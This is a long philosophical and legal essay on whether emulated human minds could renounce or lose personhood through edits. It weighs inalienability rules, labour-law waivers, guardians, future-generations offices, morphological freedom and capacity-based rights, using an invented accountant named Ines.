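Economists usually assume that a bargain between two willing people leaves both better off, so a ban needs a reason. The best-known account is *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, by the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972). It uses "entitlement" for whatever the law gives one side when interests conflict, such as a householder's right to quiet or a factory's right to make noise. The law can protect an entitlement in three ways. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must pay a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it and pay a price set by the state, as when a government buys land for a road over the owner's objection. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not transfer it even to a willing buyer.

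Their first reason for the third rule is harm to other people. If Taney sells land to a polluter, his neighbours suffer. Together they might be willing to pay him not to sell, but there are too many of them to organise the payment, since each hopes the others will pay. If the damage clearly exceeds the polluter's gain, the most efficient solution is to forbid the sale. They apply similar reasoning to a man who sells himself into slavery, which distresses people who hate to see slaves. Nobody can put an objective price on that distress, so the state can't charge the buyer for it and must either ignore it or forbid the sale.

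Although the nine accountants who lose pay to the first editor seem to be in the neighbours' position, economists don't normally count such a loss as a reason to interfere, because customers gain what competitors lose. Nobody forbids a typist to practise because she might take work from slower ones. So the lost pay can't justify a ban by itself. The harm has to include the lost status, and that has to outweigh what clients gain.

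Calabresi and Melamed give two further reasons that concern the seller. One is what they call self-paternalism, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens would tempt him. The other is true paternalism, the belief that other people can judge better than the seller what is good for him. The first reason fits the accountants better, since each would accept a restriction if it also bound the others. But they need protection from one another's choices more than from their own weakness.

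Calabresi and Melamed also warn that a ban always makes somebody richer, so its supporters may want to shift money even when they give other reasons. A ban on selling babies, for example, benefits people who can adopt without paying. In the example of the ten accountants, a ban would help workers at the expense of clients. Someone who thinks that emulated workers on subsistence wages deserve that help can say so openly, without claiming that the ban makes everyone better off.

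Susan Rose-Ackerman's 1985 article "Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights" showed that the law can make something inalienable in different ways. It can restrict who may hold it, what they may do with it, and whether they may sell it or give it away, in various combinations. In most countries, for instance, people may give away a kidney but not sell it. Rose-Ackerman justified such rules partly by market failures, including cases in which people can't coordinate, partly by fairness in distribution, and partly by what a democracy needs from its citizens.

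Her distinction between gifts and sales matters if Bostrom is right about which workers investors would choose. If the law stopped Ines from selling her status but let her give it away, a firm could find and copy someone who longed to give hers away. A ban on selling protected status would therefore have to cover gifts too. Neither ban would stop the race to edit in the first example, because those workers lose their status when they no longer fit a definition, not by selling it or giving it away.

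A milder rule would let Ines give up her status but always allow her to take it back. Porat and Sugarman (2019), in *Limited Inalienability Rules*, propose this compromise for some entitlements: the holder may transfer the entitlement but keeps the right to revoke the transfer without penalty, and she cannot give up that right. This would help someone who had misjudged the firm, but it would not undo a race. Once all ten accountants have made the edit, the first to reverse it and recover her status would fall from 7 to about 6.9, so none of them would use the right, even though they would all be better off if they went back together.

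Fennell (2009) points out in *Adjusting Alienability* that limits on selling something also affect who acquires it. If the law banned firms from owning emulated workers, a firm would have no reason to pay for a scan in the hope of owning the resulting worker. That is a benefit of the ban, unless a dying person could be emulated only with the firm's money.

### Wages that a worker can't sign away

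Employment law already prevents workers from giving up certain rights. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945), a night watchman had worked for the bank for almost two years without the overtime pay required by the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. More than two years after he left, the bank worked out what it owed him and offered a cheque for $423.16 if he gave up all his other claims. He signed and took the cheque, then sued for more, because the Act entitles an underpaid worker to the missing wages and an equal amount in damages.

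The Court held that his signature did not bar his claim. Justice Stanley Reed wrote that a person may not waive a private right that Congress created in the public interest if the waiver would defeat the purpose of the law. Congress had acted because employers and workers have unequal bargaining power, and some workers would otherwise agree to wages low enough to endanger national health and the flow of goods between states. If workers could waive the minimum wage, the Act would be useless. Letting them waive the damages would also defeat its purpose, since someone living on less than the minimum can't easily wait years for the rest.

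In a companion case, a box-factory worker had accepted $500 when both he and his employer knew he was owed more. He also won. The Court left open whether a worker may settle a genuine dispute about what his employer owes.

Neither result depended on whether the worker had understood the document or wanted the money. The watchman no longer even worked for the bank when he signed. A law on emulated persons could similarly void Ines's renunciation without any inquiry into her state of mind, on the ground that a right workers can sign away protects nobody once employers start asking them to do so. Bostrom and Shulman think labour laws, including minimum wages, may one day have to apply inside computers.

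A minimum wage keeps some workers out of jobs they would have taken for less, and a ban on renunciation could similarly shut emulated persons out of work that designed minds did more cheaply. The Act also sets a floor for pay but doesn't limit how productive a worker may become. The parallel therefore supports refusing to enforce Offer A, but gives little reason to stop Ines from buying better modules under Offer B.

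### Losing personhood in the small print

All this assumes that someone at least asks Ines. Most people give up rights by accepting standard terms they haven't read. In *Upload*, an Amazon comedy series first released in 2020, a company called Horizen scans dying people and runs them in a virtual resort. The hero, Nathan, accepts the terms of service on a hospital trolley. Afterwards he can't own property, work or make contracts. His girlfriend holds the account and controls what he buys, wears and eats. If an account holder stops paying, Horizen can delete the upload.

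JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), by the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin, uses the series to examine contracts of adhesion, standard contracts that one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse. They think a Californian court would uphold Horizen's terms. Under California law, unequal bargaining power alone does not make such a contract unenforceable; its terms must also be unfairly harsh or one-sided. The courts in the series don't treat uploads as persons, so they would not see harsh treatment of an upload as harsh treatment of a person.

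A real court could avoid that reasoning, which would let the contract remove the only person who could complain about it. Under California's statute, a court considers whether a term was unconscionable when the parties made the contract, and Nathan was then a living man with all his rights. A term that would have him wake up as someone else's property could hardly be more one-sided. If Horizen then made him work, he could also argue that the law has refused to enforce contracts of servitude since *Clyatt*, but he would first have to persuade the court that he was still the man who signed.

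Nathan's signature is also much weaker evidence of consent than Ines's. She has read three offers and can decline them all, whereas he had minutes to live and would have died if he had refused. An emulated person would face similar pressure after the scan whenever she needed somewhere to run. She can turn down a job, but she can't exist without a computer, so a clause in the hosting company's terms could take her status more easily than any employer could. If every host used the same clause, she couldn't avoid it by switching hosts.

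In the series, campaigners who see that only the rich can afford Horizen demand that everyone have the right to be uploaded. Marinotti and Lubin object that this amounts to a right to enter a labour camp. But the campaigners have a point, since an upload with few rights may still prefer his life to being dead. Whether banning the clause would deprive him of that life depends on how the company makes money. Horizen collects monthly fees, so it could probably do without owning its customers. A company that scanned poor people for free and relied on income from their work might close under a ban, and the people it would have scanned would die instead.

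## Who could protect later versions that cannot yet speak for themselves?

When Ines signs for a copy that has not yet run, the copy has no say in the decision. When she accepts an edit to her only running instance, the resulting mind has no say either, because it does not exist until after the edit. Under Offer C, it could not defend its interests even after the edit. Someone else would have to act for these successors. The candidates are an earlier version of the same mind, a guardian or committee, a public office, and protectors whom emulated persons choose and pay for themselves. None of these exists for emulated persons, so the evidence comes from bodies that protect children, research subjects and people not yet born.

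### A saved version with a veto

Bostrom and Shulman's safeguards against harmful edits include procedures in which an earlier saved state of a mind approves or vetoes changes "after observing their effects". They don't describe the steps. For Offer B, the procedure might work as follows.

1. Before the firm starts preparing Ines for the offer, an independent custodian stores a copy of her.
2. The firm's engineers install the modules.
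3. The edited Ines lives and works for three months, keeping her protected status throughout.
4. The custodian runs the saved version for a week. She reads the records, talks to the edited Ines and questions people who know her.
5. If the saved version approves, the edit stands. If she vetoes it, the custodian stops the edited mind and Ines resumes from the stored copy.

If the edit changed Ines's motives, her approval afterward is weak evidence, but the saved version still judges by motives the engineers never touched. The saved version might notice that the edited Ines no longer quarrels with her brother, which the edited Ines might not think worth mentioning. After Offer C, the saved version could describe a loss that the edited Ines could not.

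The main objection is that a saved version may simply dislike change. A saved fifteen-year-old might veto the career, religion and spouse that he would have at thirty. If, to use invented figures, saved versions approve 70 per cent of good edits and 20 per cent of bad ones, a court that began at even odds should put the chance that an edit was good at about 78 per cent after an approval and 27 per cent after a veto. The saved version's verdict is far more informative than that of a mind whose deepest desires the edit has changed, but her veto would block three good edits in ten. It would help to ask her only whether the edit did what she had agreed to and made no other changes.

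She would also have a personal stake. If the custodian switches her off after an approval but lets her resume Ines's life after a veto, she has a strong reason to veto. The custodian could instead stop her in either case and, after a veto, restart Ines from the original stored copy. The reviewer would then lose her week of memories whatever she decided, although she might still prefer that someone like her go on living.

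A veto could also end a mind that wants to continue. After three months the edited Ines has new memories and perhaps new friends, and she is a competent adult. If the edit had made her someone new, then on Buchanan and Brock's view, letting an earlier individual dispose of her would violate her rights. A shorter trial would leave her with less to lose but would also reveal less. The custodian could store her instead of deleting her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest spending about 0.1 per cent of the budget for running today's AIs on preserving their states, so storage might be cheap, but a stored mind that nobody intends to run again is not much better off than a dead one. The law could instead let both versions continue. Ines would then need to decide in advance who would keep her flat, her clients and her savings.

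Someone must also pay to run the saved version. The accountant in the earlier example earned 10 units and running any mind cost 5, so running both versions throughout the trial would take all her pay. Running the saved version for one week in thirteen would add only about 0.4 units. The firm could reasonably pay this, provided the custodian's fee didn't depend on the result.

The saved version is accountable only to the custodian who decides when she runs. She is also the wrong judge of an edit to a separate copy. In that case the earlier version is Ines herself, who has a conflict of interest because the firm is paying her.

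### A guardian or a committee

Courts face a similar conflict when a parent and child have opposing interests in a lawsuit. A judge can appoint a guardian ad litem, who represents the child in that case and answers to the court.

In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt discusses the first "mindclones", her word for software versions of particular people. They cannot consent to the experiments that create them. She argues that a review board, a lawyer or a certified "cyberpsychiatrist" could consent for a mindclone and attach conditions, just as parents may consent to experimental treatment for a newborn. She adds that whoever consents must care more about the mind's interests than about the experiment's success.

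Rothblatt would have the committee give permission in stages. Engineers would first build the mind's reasoning, feelings and memories separately. They would need approval to connect these parts, at first only partly and briefly, much as drug companies begin by giving healthy volunteers a very small dose. If instruments showed a serious problem, the engineers would put the mind into a "sleep mode". A committee could treat an edit to Ines's copy in the same way. It could let the firm run the edited copy for an hour, then examine the copy before letting it run for a day.

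This depends on the committee knowing whether there is anyone to protect. Rothblatt, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that a being with no concept of itself cannot personally suffer, even if it registers pain. A committee that accepted this might conclude that nobody could wrong a copy edited under Offer C if the edit had also left it with little sense of itself. Many people would reject that view, and if the committee were mistaken, the harm would fall on the copies least able to report it.

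A guardian also needs a standard for deciding what to approve. A sick child's guardian can compare treatment with no treatment. But if the guardian of a mind that does not exist yet asks only whether it will be glad to exist, she will approve the creation of any servant who would be content. Ines's copy is an easier case because, without the edit, the stored copy could run as a full person. Its guardian can ask whether the edit serves that person, and the edit in Offer C does not.

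Rothblatt offers a second approach that needs no guardian. She thinks a mindclone and its original are the same person, so the original's consent is enough, as it would be for plastic surgery. Her argument may cover an exact copy with the same rights as the original. It doesn't cover a copy who bears the loss alone, and her surgery comparison excludes cases where a doctor harms a patient without some compensating benefit.

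Existing committees give limited reassurance. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) cites research that is very critical of the boards that review experiments on people, and other research that finds no practical way to measure how well the boards work. It also cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A board may work even if nobody can measure its success, and the effect of an investigation is hard to isolate because investigated families differ from other families.

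A guardian for a single copy could miss how mass copying affects everyone else, so an institution that considers those wider effects is needed.

### A public office for future people

Several countries have created offices to represent people not yet born. Like Ines's successors, those people have no say when others make decisions about them, although a successor may exist within hours and is often a known individual.

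The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* reprints the law that created Israel's office in 2001. According to its explanatory note, politicians tend to solve their voters' current problems and leave the long-term effects to another government. The Commissioner received every bill and could demand documents from ministries and other public bodies, with exceptions such as national security. Committee chairs had to invite him to debates on bills he had marked as relevant and give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion, a summary of which went to the full parliament. The Speaker appointed him for five years and could remove him only with a committee's agreement and only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction.

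The right to reasonable time was the strongest of these powers. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, describes it as an informal veto, because a committee might have to postpone its discussion. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), the only Commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, said he rarely used it, and only behind the scenes, because delay risked "antagonism from all sides". His term ended in 2006, and the Knesset abolished the Commission the next year. Members objected to its cost and its interference in their work. The law protected the Commissioner from dismissal but did not stop the Knesset from abolishing his post.

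Hungary's office could go to court. Parliament created it in 2007 and, according to a presentation published by the OECD, elected the first Commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008 after three failed votes. Krajnyák explains that the Commissioner could call on anyone who was illegally damaging the environment to stop and, if that failed, ask a court to forbid the damage and order repairs. He seldom went to court, because people saw this as partly the job of the environmental authorities.

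A new constitution ended Fülöp's independence in January 2012. It put a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights in charge, with a deputy for future generations who may propose lawsuits but not bring them. The power to sue polluters disappeared. Fülöp had asked the Constitutional Court to review the change, but the new Commissioner, as his office's legal successor, did not want to continue the case, and the court rejected it. Fülöp became the deputy, with a staff of four, according to a poster from the research project Converge. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Deputy Commissioner leaves Office* records that he resigned effective 1 September 2012.

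The weaker post has still had some influence. Krajnyák describes a 2017 decision in which the Constitutional Court relied on a joint opinion from the Commissioner and the deputy, and held that the state could not sell protected nature areas without a legal guarantee of their preservation. In 2018 the court struck down a rule allowing unlimited drilling of wells, again citing the deputy's arguments. The President of the Republic had brought that case.

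Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Under an Act of 2015 the Commissioner can give advice, carry out research and publish recommendations, and he used his formal review power in Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026). He has also called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales, though this call is not an order. The office's supporters credit it with changes to school meals, river protection and transport, but those claims come largely from the office itself, and it is hard to know what the government would have done without it. Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* gives a more concrete example, in which Câr-y-Môr, a seaweed farm, relied on the Act in a successful appeal against a short-term licence. People outside the office can therefore use the Act too.

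In these three cases, the office that could delay legislation lasted one term, the office that could sue lost that power, and the office that mainly advises has survived for ten years. Three countries with different politics can't establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern when an office answers to the politicians it obstructs. An office that delayed edits by private firms would obstruct employers instead, and parliaments tolerate many regulators that do that. It would still need its own right to go to court, which would be safer in a constitution than in a statute.

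Such an office could examine a whole class of edits at once, so it would suit the race among the ten accountants better than Ines's case. For individual cases, the Children's Commissioner for Wales is a closer model. Her office handled more than 600 requests for advice and assistance in a year, according to Shipton's *Children's Commissioner calls for children's rights to be made legally enforceable*. But twenty-five years after the post began, she is still asking the Welsh government to make the rights in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child enforceable in court.

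### One protector or several?

Chomanski thinks any single protector would be dangerous. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. She is less vulnerable if more people can provide it, if she needs it less, or if rules limit his discretion. An emulated person is vulnerable in this sense to whoever controls the computer she runs on.

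Anders Sandberg has suggested giving emulated persons legal ownership of their hardware, together with strict privacy and perhaps encryption. Chomanski replies that ordinary people would have to enforce these protections, and we are assuming that ordinary people can't be trusted with such power. In his thought experiment, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to bring a frozen embryo to life as a child. The genie will implant a device that lets Balthasar alone change the child's personality or kill the child. Accepting would be harmless if everyone were perfectly just, but wrong if people were cruel. Among ordinary people, the answer depends on what restrains Balthasar, and any official who supervises him would need restraining too.

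Chomanski proposes giving emulated persons a choice of protectors. If they can earn money, they will pay for protection, and companies will compete to provide it. Each company would look for badly protected minds because they are potential customers. States could compete in the same way if emulated persons could choose their citizenship and take their taxes with them. If emulation preserves personal identity, people could hire a protector before they are scanned.

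The main difficulty, which Chomanski raises himself, is that states might compete for research laboratories by narrowing what counts as abuse. He says he doesn't know how to solve this. Competition among other protectors has a similar problem, because it serves whoever chooses the protector. Ines might choose a strict one, but if employers preferred workers with lax ones, she would lose work until she switched. Accountants who could no longer cover their running costs could not pay a protector. A mind edited under Offer C could not compare protectors, so the firm would choose one for it. Ines could also leave only if whoever controls her computer released her.

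Chomanski's case against a central protector is also incomplete. He doubts that voters would follow the issue closely enough to correct a bad agency, but he doesn't rule out democratic control. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any computer that can house digital minds, and they suggest how to limit a central inspector's power. The inspector could be a digital mind with full access to a private machine. It would report only whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked.

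A mixed arrangement seems safer than either extreme. One legislature could set a minimum standard that no protector may undercut, and several independent bodies could enforce it. This would keep Chomanski's option of leaving a bad protector without letting protectors compete by lowering the standard. States could still compete with one another, and preventing that would take a treaty.

### Who could go to court?

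All these protectors face a difficulty once the edited mind stops being a legal person. Elg could sue to prove that she was American because the courts were open to her even if she was not. An edited Ines might need protected status before a court would hear her argument that she still had it. Dred Scott faced a similar barrier in 1857, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against his suit for freedom partly because it held that he was not a citizen and so could not sue in federal court.

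Other people might sue instead. For emulated animals, which could not hire a protector, Chomanski suggests letting anyone with legal standing sue on an abused mind's behalf and keep part of the damages, so that people would have a reason to look for abuse. He admits that claimants would then profit from abuse, and suggests that companies insuring the creators against such suits might help limit the problem. But people can sue only if someone has broken a legal duty. Animal welfare laws impose duties towards beings that are not persons, but these duties can be narrow. The U.S. Animal Welfare Act, for example, leaves out farm animals and most of the rats and mice used in research.

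Suits on behalf of future generations suggest another route. Krajnyák reports that courts tend to be more receptive to climate cases when the people suing include children or young people, whom they treat as members of future generations. A court might likewise hear a suit by Nora, Ines's existing copy, on behalf of later copies that a firm planned to make without status. It would be less sympathetic to Ines, who agreed to the arrangement and took the money.

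| Protector | Answers to | Before the edit | After the edited mind has lost personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved earlier version | The custodian who runs her | Can refuse the offer, as Ines can | Can sue if she is running and still has status |
| Guardian or committee | The court or authority that appointed it | Can refuse consent or attach conditions | May have no client whom the court recognises |
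| Public office | Parliament | Can delay a whole class of edits, if the law allows | Can sue only if a statute lets it sue in its own name |
| Hired protector | Whoever pays | Can negotiate terms | Can enforce any contract of its own with the firm |
| Outside claimant, as Chomanski proposes | The court | Has no abuse to complain of yet | Can sue if the law imposes duties towards non-persons |

Review is therefore most important before the edit. At that point everyone recognises Ines as a person with a claim against alteration, and the firm can't lawfully proceed without her waiver. A judge can order a delay without doing much harm. Afterwards there may be no claimant, the evidence is on the firm's own computers, and a court that orders a reversal may end a mind that wants to live.

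The saved version's veto is the awkward case because she can observe the edit only after it has happened. The veto works only if the custodian has the stored copy before the engineers start and the edited mind keeps her status until the review is over. For a copy that has never run, the guardian has to act while the copy is still in storage, and the firm would have to tell someone that it exists.

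## Should the law forbid the edit, or let the status survive it?

However good the review before an edit, a legislature still has to decide what happens to Ines if she goes ahead. It can make protected status inalienable by banning the edits that would end it, or by allowing them and keeping the status in place. Under a ban, she keeps her rights but can't have the modules in Offer B. If the status survives the edit, she can have both, and the law ends up protecting minds that are less and less like a human's.

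Suppose the law counts a mind as an emulated person if at least half of it comes from the scan, and each module replaces a tenth (both figures are invented). If the law forbids edits that would end her status, Ines may buy five modules but not a sixth, even if the sixth changes her no more than the first did. If her status survives edits, she may buy all ten and legally remain an emulated person, even with nothing left of the original scan. No source works through this choice for emulated persons, so what follows about Ines is again inference.

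A ban also doesn't protect Ines's status if the firm breaks it. Once the firm installs the sixth module, she no longer meets the definition and loses her rights, while the firm pays a fine and keeps her as its accountant. To close this gap, the law would have to let status survive at least the edits it forbids, and the ban would then need some purpose other than preserving her status.

### The case for changing oneself

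Anyone defending a ban must also answer the argument that people have a right to change themselves. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, derives that right from rights most people already accept. Someone with a right to live and to seek happiness needs the freedom to act, and that freedom is of little use if others control her body. If her happiness requires a change to her body, she has a right to make it. Sandberg includes the brain, because he thinks freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity. An emulated person would ordinarily exercise this freedom by editing her software.

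Morphological freedom is a negative right. Nobody may force Ines to change or stop her from changing, but nobody has to help her. Read narrowly, the right would let her buy the modules and let the state withdraw her status afterwards. But Sandberg argues that disabled people need protection from discrimination for having a different body as well as a ban on compulsory treatment, because under the ban alone an official could still press them to accept a cure by publicly calling them irresponsible. On that reasoning, a law that lets Ines edit her mind and then lets someone own her does not respect her freedom, so the right supports letting the status survive.

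Sandberg also thinks that any legal line between natural and modified bodies will seem arbitrary as technology advances, and will fail to protect some people who need protection. The sixth module is an example. He also argues that a central authority's mistakes affect a whole society, while an individual's mistake affects mainly her. This is less convincing for minds that firms can copy. If a firm made a million copies of Ines after a bad edit, her mistake would be as widespread as any government's.

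### Where the freedom runs out

Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults. He sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a hard case, so he gives Ines no clear right to an edit that would make her love the firm's accounts.

Sandberg, in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, goes on to call the freedom inalienable, because he thinks that being able to change oneself deliberately is part of being a person. This counts against Offer A, since Ines would be giving up her claim that others not alter her. How far the freedom extends depends on its basis, and he takes three possibilities from the philosopher Patrick Hopkins:

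- If the right rests on autonomy, it can't cover changes that undermine autonomy.
- If it rests on a person's interests, it excludes changes that defeat them, and Sandberg thinks a permanent loss of cognitive capacity does so in nearly all cases.
- If it rests on a human nature that includes changing oneself, the ability to change is the one thing a person may not remove.

All three exclude Offer C, and none excludes Offer B. Ines therefore couldn't appeal to morphological freedom against a ban on Offer C, except perhaps by arguing that paying for her friend's treatment makes hers one of the rare cases in which the loss serves her interests. The law permits many things that nobody has a moral right to do, so this doesn't prove that the state should ban the offer.

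Some edits leave a person's abilities alone but stop her from ever changing her mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine a religious believer who modifies himself so that he is much less likely to doubt his faith and will never undo the modification. He uses his freedom to change himself in a way that leaves him with much less of it. Bostrom and Shulman similarly want to avoid early choices that could accidentally remove the will to reverse them, and their safeguards include restrictions on some kinds of mental modification.

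Sandberg expects most people to set limits for themselves. He cites a survey in which between 35 and 54 per cent of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, memory or mathematical ability, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness. They seemed to want to get better at being who they already were. But the firm would be paying Ines, and a survey about enhancement can't show what edits people would accept for money.

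Carrico's *Morphological freedom* (2006) also objects on economic grounds to treating morphological freedom as a purely negative liberty. Carrico doubts that specific legal entitlements follow from the feeling that we own our bodies. According to Sandberg, Carrico also thinks that real consent depends on conditions such as trustworthy information, a guaranteed income and health care. An emulated person who has to accept an edit to pay for the computer she runs on lacks those conditions. Banning the edit would remove one bad option but leave her just as poor. A guaranteed place to run would help her more.

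### Standards for the minds that people make

A narrower ban would depend on the mind an edit produces, regardless of how much of that mind came from the scan. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest minimum standards for the digital minds that society allows to exist. Under these standards, a sentient digital mind should be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse a task for good reasons, and say that it wants to leave its circumstances. They would also consider banning some designs, such as a simulation of a living person who hasn't agreed to it.

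They don't discuss editing, but their standards easily extend to it. Nobody could use an edit to produce a mind that would be illegal to build from scratch. Offer B would pass, since Ines can still complain, refuse and ask to leave. Offer C would fail, because a mind that can't form plans could hardly refuse a task for a reason or want to live differently. Since the rule would ignore consent, a court wouldn't have to find out whether anyone had pressured Ines. The rule would also spare other workers from having to match anyone who accepted Offer C, and the firm couldn't avoid it by building a new accountant that can't form plans.

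The standards offer less protection against the edit for contentment. Ines would truthfully say that she loves the work, and she could refuse a task if she wanted to. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect developers to face commercial pressure to train AI systems to express a preference for servitude. A mind's statements about its interests are least informative when its maker has chosen those interests. A legislature could add Schwitzgebel and Garza's condition that the mind must be free to develop other values, or require a trial period that a saved earlier version of the mind could end.

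The rule would also need careful wording. If it governed which minds may exist, it could outlaw an emulated person who had lost her ability to plan because of a hardware fault. It should therefore bind the people who make and edit minds, and never count against the mind itself. The standards cover only sentient minds, so the firm could try to avoid them by claiming that its edit had removed feeling as well as planning. The law should therefore apply the standards to any mind that was sentient before the edit.

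### What survival costs when copying is cheap

If the law bans only edits like Offer C, emulated persons must keep their status after any other edit. This could become a large burden, because emulated persons can multiply much faster than humans. A firm that started with one edited accountant and doubled the number of copies every day would have more than a million after twenty days, each entitled to whatever the status provides.

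Voting is the clearest problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that giving every AI instance a vote would hand most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Letting status survive every edit would make this worse for emulated persons, because a firm could rewrite its copies' political loyalties and keep all their votes. If edits could end status, the copies might lose their votes when the firm rewrote them.

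If the copies of one person share a single vote, it would be better for each to split her own share when she is copied than for all of them to have equal shares. Suppose Ines and Nora are two such copies, with half a vote each. If Ines then made one more copy, she and the new copy would have a quarter each, and Nora would keep her half. With equal shares, Nora would lose influence each time Ines had herself copied.

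Welfare payments don't divide in this way, because a payment that covers one mind's running costs won't cover anyone's if a thousand minds share it. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net, such as a basic income, would require limits on reproduction almost immediately, whereas for humans the problem is very distant. They would also regulate the creation of minds to prevent lives that are not adequately good. One way to do both would be to require anyone who makes a copy to deposit enough money to run it for a long period. Hubbard's *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), a law article on whether artificial beings could be persons, considers whether a copy might instead claim support from the original, as a child does from a parent. That seems fair if Ines made a copy to help with her own work, but if a firm made a thousand copies, the firm should pay.

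Basic rights cost less. Respecting a right not to be owned requires courts and inspectors but no payment to each copy, and a mind that nobody can afford to run could at least be stored instead of deleted. The strongest practical worry about extending even these rights to minds far from the human pattern is that they could give those minds too much power. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour considering rights to hold property, make contracts and sue, but warn that some rights could make it easier for AI systems to take control from humans, suddenly or gradually. A right not to be deleted gives a mind much less power than a vote does, so it is safer to extend.

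### Is the privilege itself unjust?

Letting status survive edits also has the awkward result that the law could treat two identical minds differently. After ten modules, Ines may have nothing left of her scan. An engineer could in principle build a designed mind exactly like hers, with the same skills, temper and apparent memories. The law would protect Ines but allow someone to own the other mind.

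Bostrom and Shulman's principle of ontogeny non-discrimination addresses this pair. It holds that two minds that work in the same way and have the same experiences should have the same moral status, whatever their origin. A companion principle covers beings that differ only in what they are made of. The two principles are mainly meant to prevent digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". Bostrom and Shulman add that the principles may need limits to fit a politically workable society.

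Taking protection away from Ines could satisfy the principle. Tennessee's law comes close to that, since it probably doesn't count either mind as a "person". But if an emulation has the moral status of the human it continues, and the designed mind has the same status as the emulation, treating them as property wrongs both.

A law that followed the principle would base at least the basic rights on what a mind can do. Ines would then lose nothing by accepting Offer B, so she wouldn't need a rule that lets her status survive edits. Only Offer C would threaten her basic rights.

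There are two detailed versions of this approach, neither written mainly about emulated persons. Hubbard would grant self-ownership, barring very good reasons not to, to any artificial being that can think and communicate in complex ways, has a sense of itself and a plan for its life, and can live in a community with others. He thinks modified humans would probably pass this test however radically they had been altered, though ordinary humans who couldn't compete with them might be tempted to deny them status. He also sees a danger that enhanced people might regard ordinary humans as disabled and allow them fewer civil and political rights. A test of capacities should therefore set a threshold and give everyone above it equal basic rights.

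Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, begin from the philosopher John Rawls's view that anyone with two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, is a full member of society. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an artificial being could have both without feeling anything, though they don't think any current AI system does. They consider adding a requirement of sentience, abandoning Rawls's account, or giving artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans. They tentatively prefer to accept artificial persons as persons while working out afresh what different kinds of person owe one another, since artificial persons would differ from humans in their identity over time, the conditions of their survival and their reasons to cooperate.

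That approach would let the law treat a copy as a full person while giving her a quarter of a vote. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also say that the two powers belong to beings that persist, and doubt that something running for a few minutes could be a person. A firm might exploit such a rule by deleting each copy of Ines at the end of the day. The answer would be to ask how long the copy could have lived if the firm had left her alone.

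*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now because the step would obscure questions of accountability and moral status. It also warns that comparing AI with oppressed humans overlooks the difference between sentience and simulation. This is a reasonable objection to recognising today's systems, but it doesn't justify denying rights to a designed mind that was Ines's equal. Courts would still need a way to tell such a mind from a good imitation, and nobody has one yet.

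### Reasons to favour emulated persons

Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions to their non-discrimination principles, but neither gives Ines a claim that an equally capable designed mind lacks. The first is Warren's appeal to relationships, which helps those whose own abilities would give them a low status, such as babies and pets. The designed mind already qualifies through its abilities, and it could have friends too. Warren's view would matter after Offer C, when Ines's relationships with her brother and old friends might still give the law a reason to protect what was left of her.

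The second exception, Kagan's, depends on how close a being came to having typical human abilities. After Offer C, Ines would have an even stronger claim than the disabled humans he had in mind, since she once had those abilities. But Kagan's reasoning might also protect some designed minds, such as one that engineers built to be able to plan before blocking the ability. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that an AI held back only by a removable limit has more potential than one that would need extensive changes.

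Other reasons for unequal treatment are compatible with equal moral status. Bostrom and Shulman note that parents owe more to their own children than to other people's, and that many moral theories give weight to promises. If a state promised people that they would keep their rights after a scan destroyed their brains, it would have a special reason to keep its word to Ines. It would have made no such promise to the designed mind. Its promise to Ines would justify being especially strict about her rights, but it wouldn't justify anyone owning the designed mind.

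Existing law may offer emulated persons the best support. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. Law creates fictional persons, such as corporations, and can abolish them, but it merely recognises natural persons, whose rights as persons rest on facts about what they are. Under the United Nations definition, legal identity, the recognised form of natural personhood, begins with registration after birth and ends with a death certificate. If an emulation is the same human who was born, a renunciation or a set of modules doesn't end her legal identity, because neither is a death. The argument depends on a court accepting that she survived the scan. It could also cover designed minds, since Alexander and colleagues think that the law may have to treat some sufficiently advanced and individual AI systems as persons.

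### Five rules and six cases

The table compares five rules for the firm's three offers, each applied either to Ines or to a copy that has not yet run. Renunciation with safeguards follows American practice for giving up citizenship. It requires an interview and proof of intent, and no one can renounce for anyone else. The table assumes that the law protects a copy from the moment it is made, except under free renunciation.

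| Case | Free renunciation | Renunciation with safeguards | Status that survives edits | Banned edits | Capacity-based status for all minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
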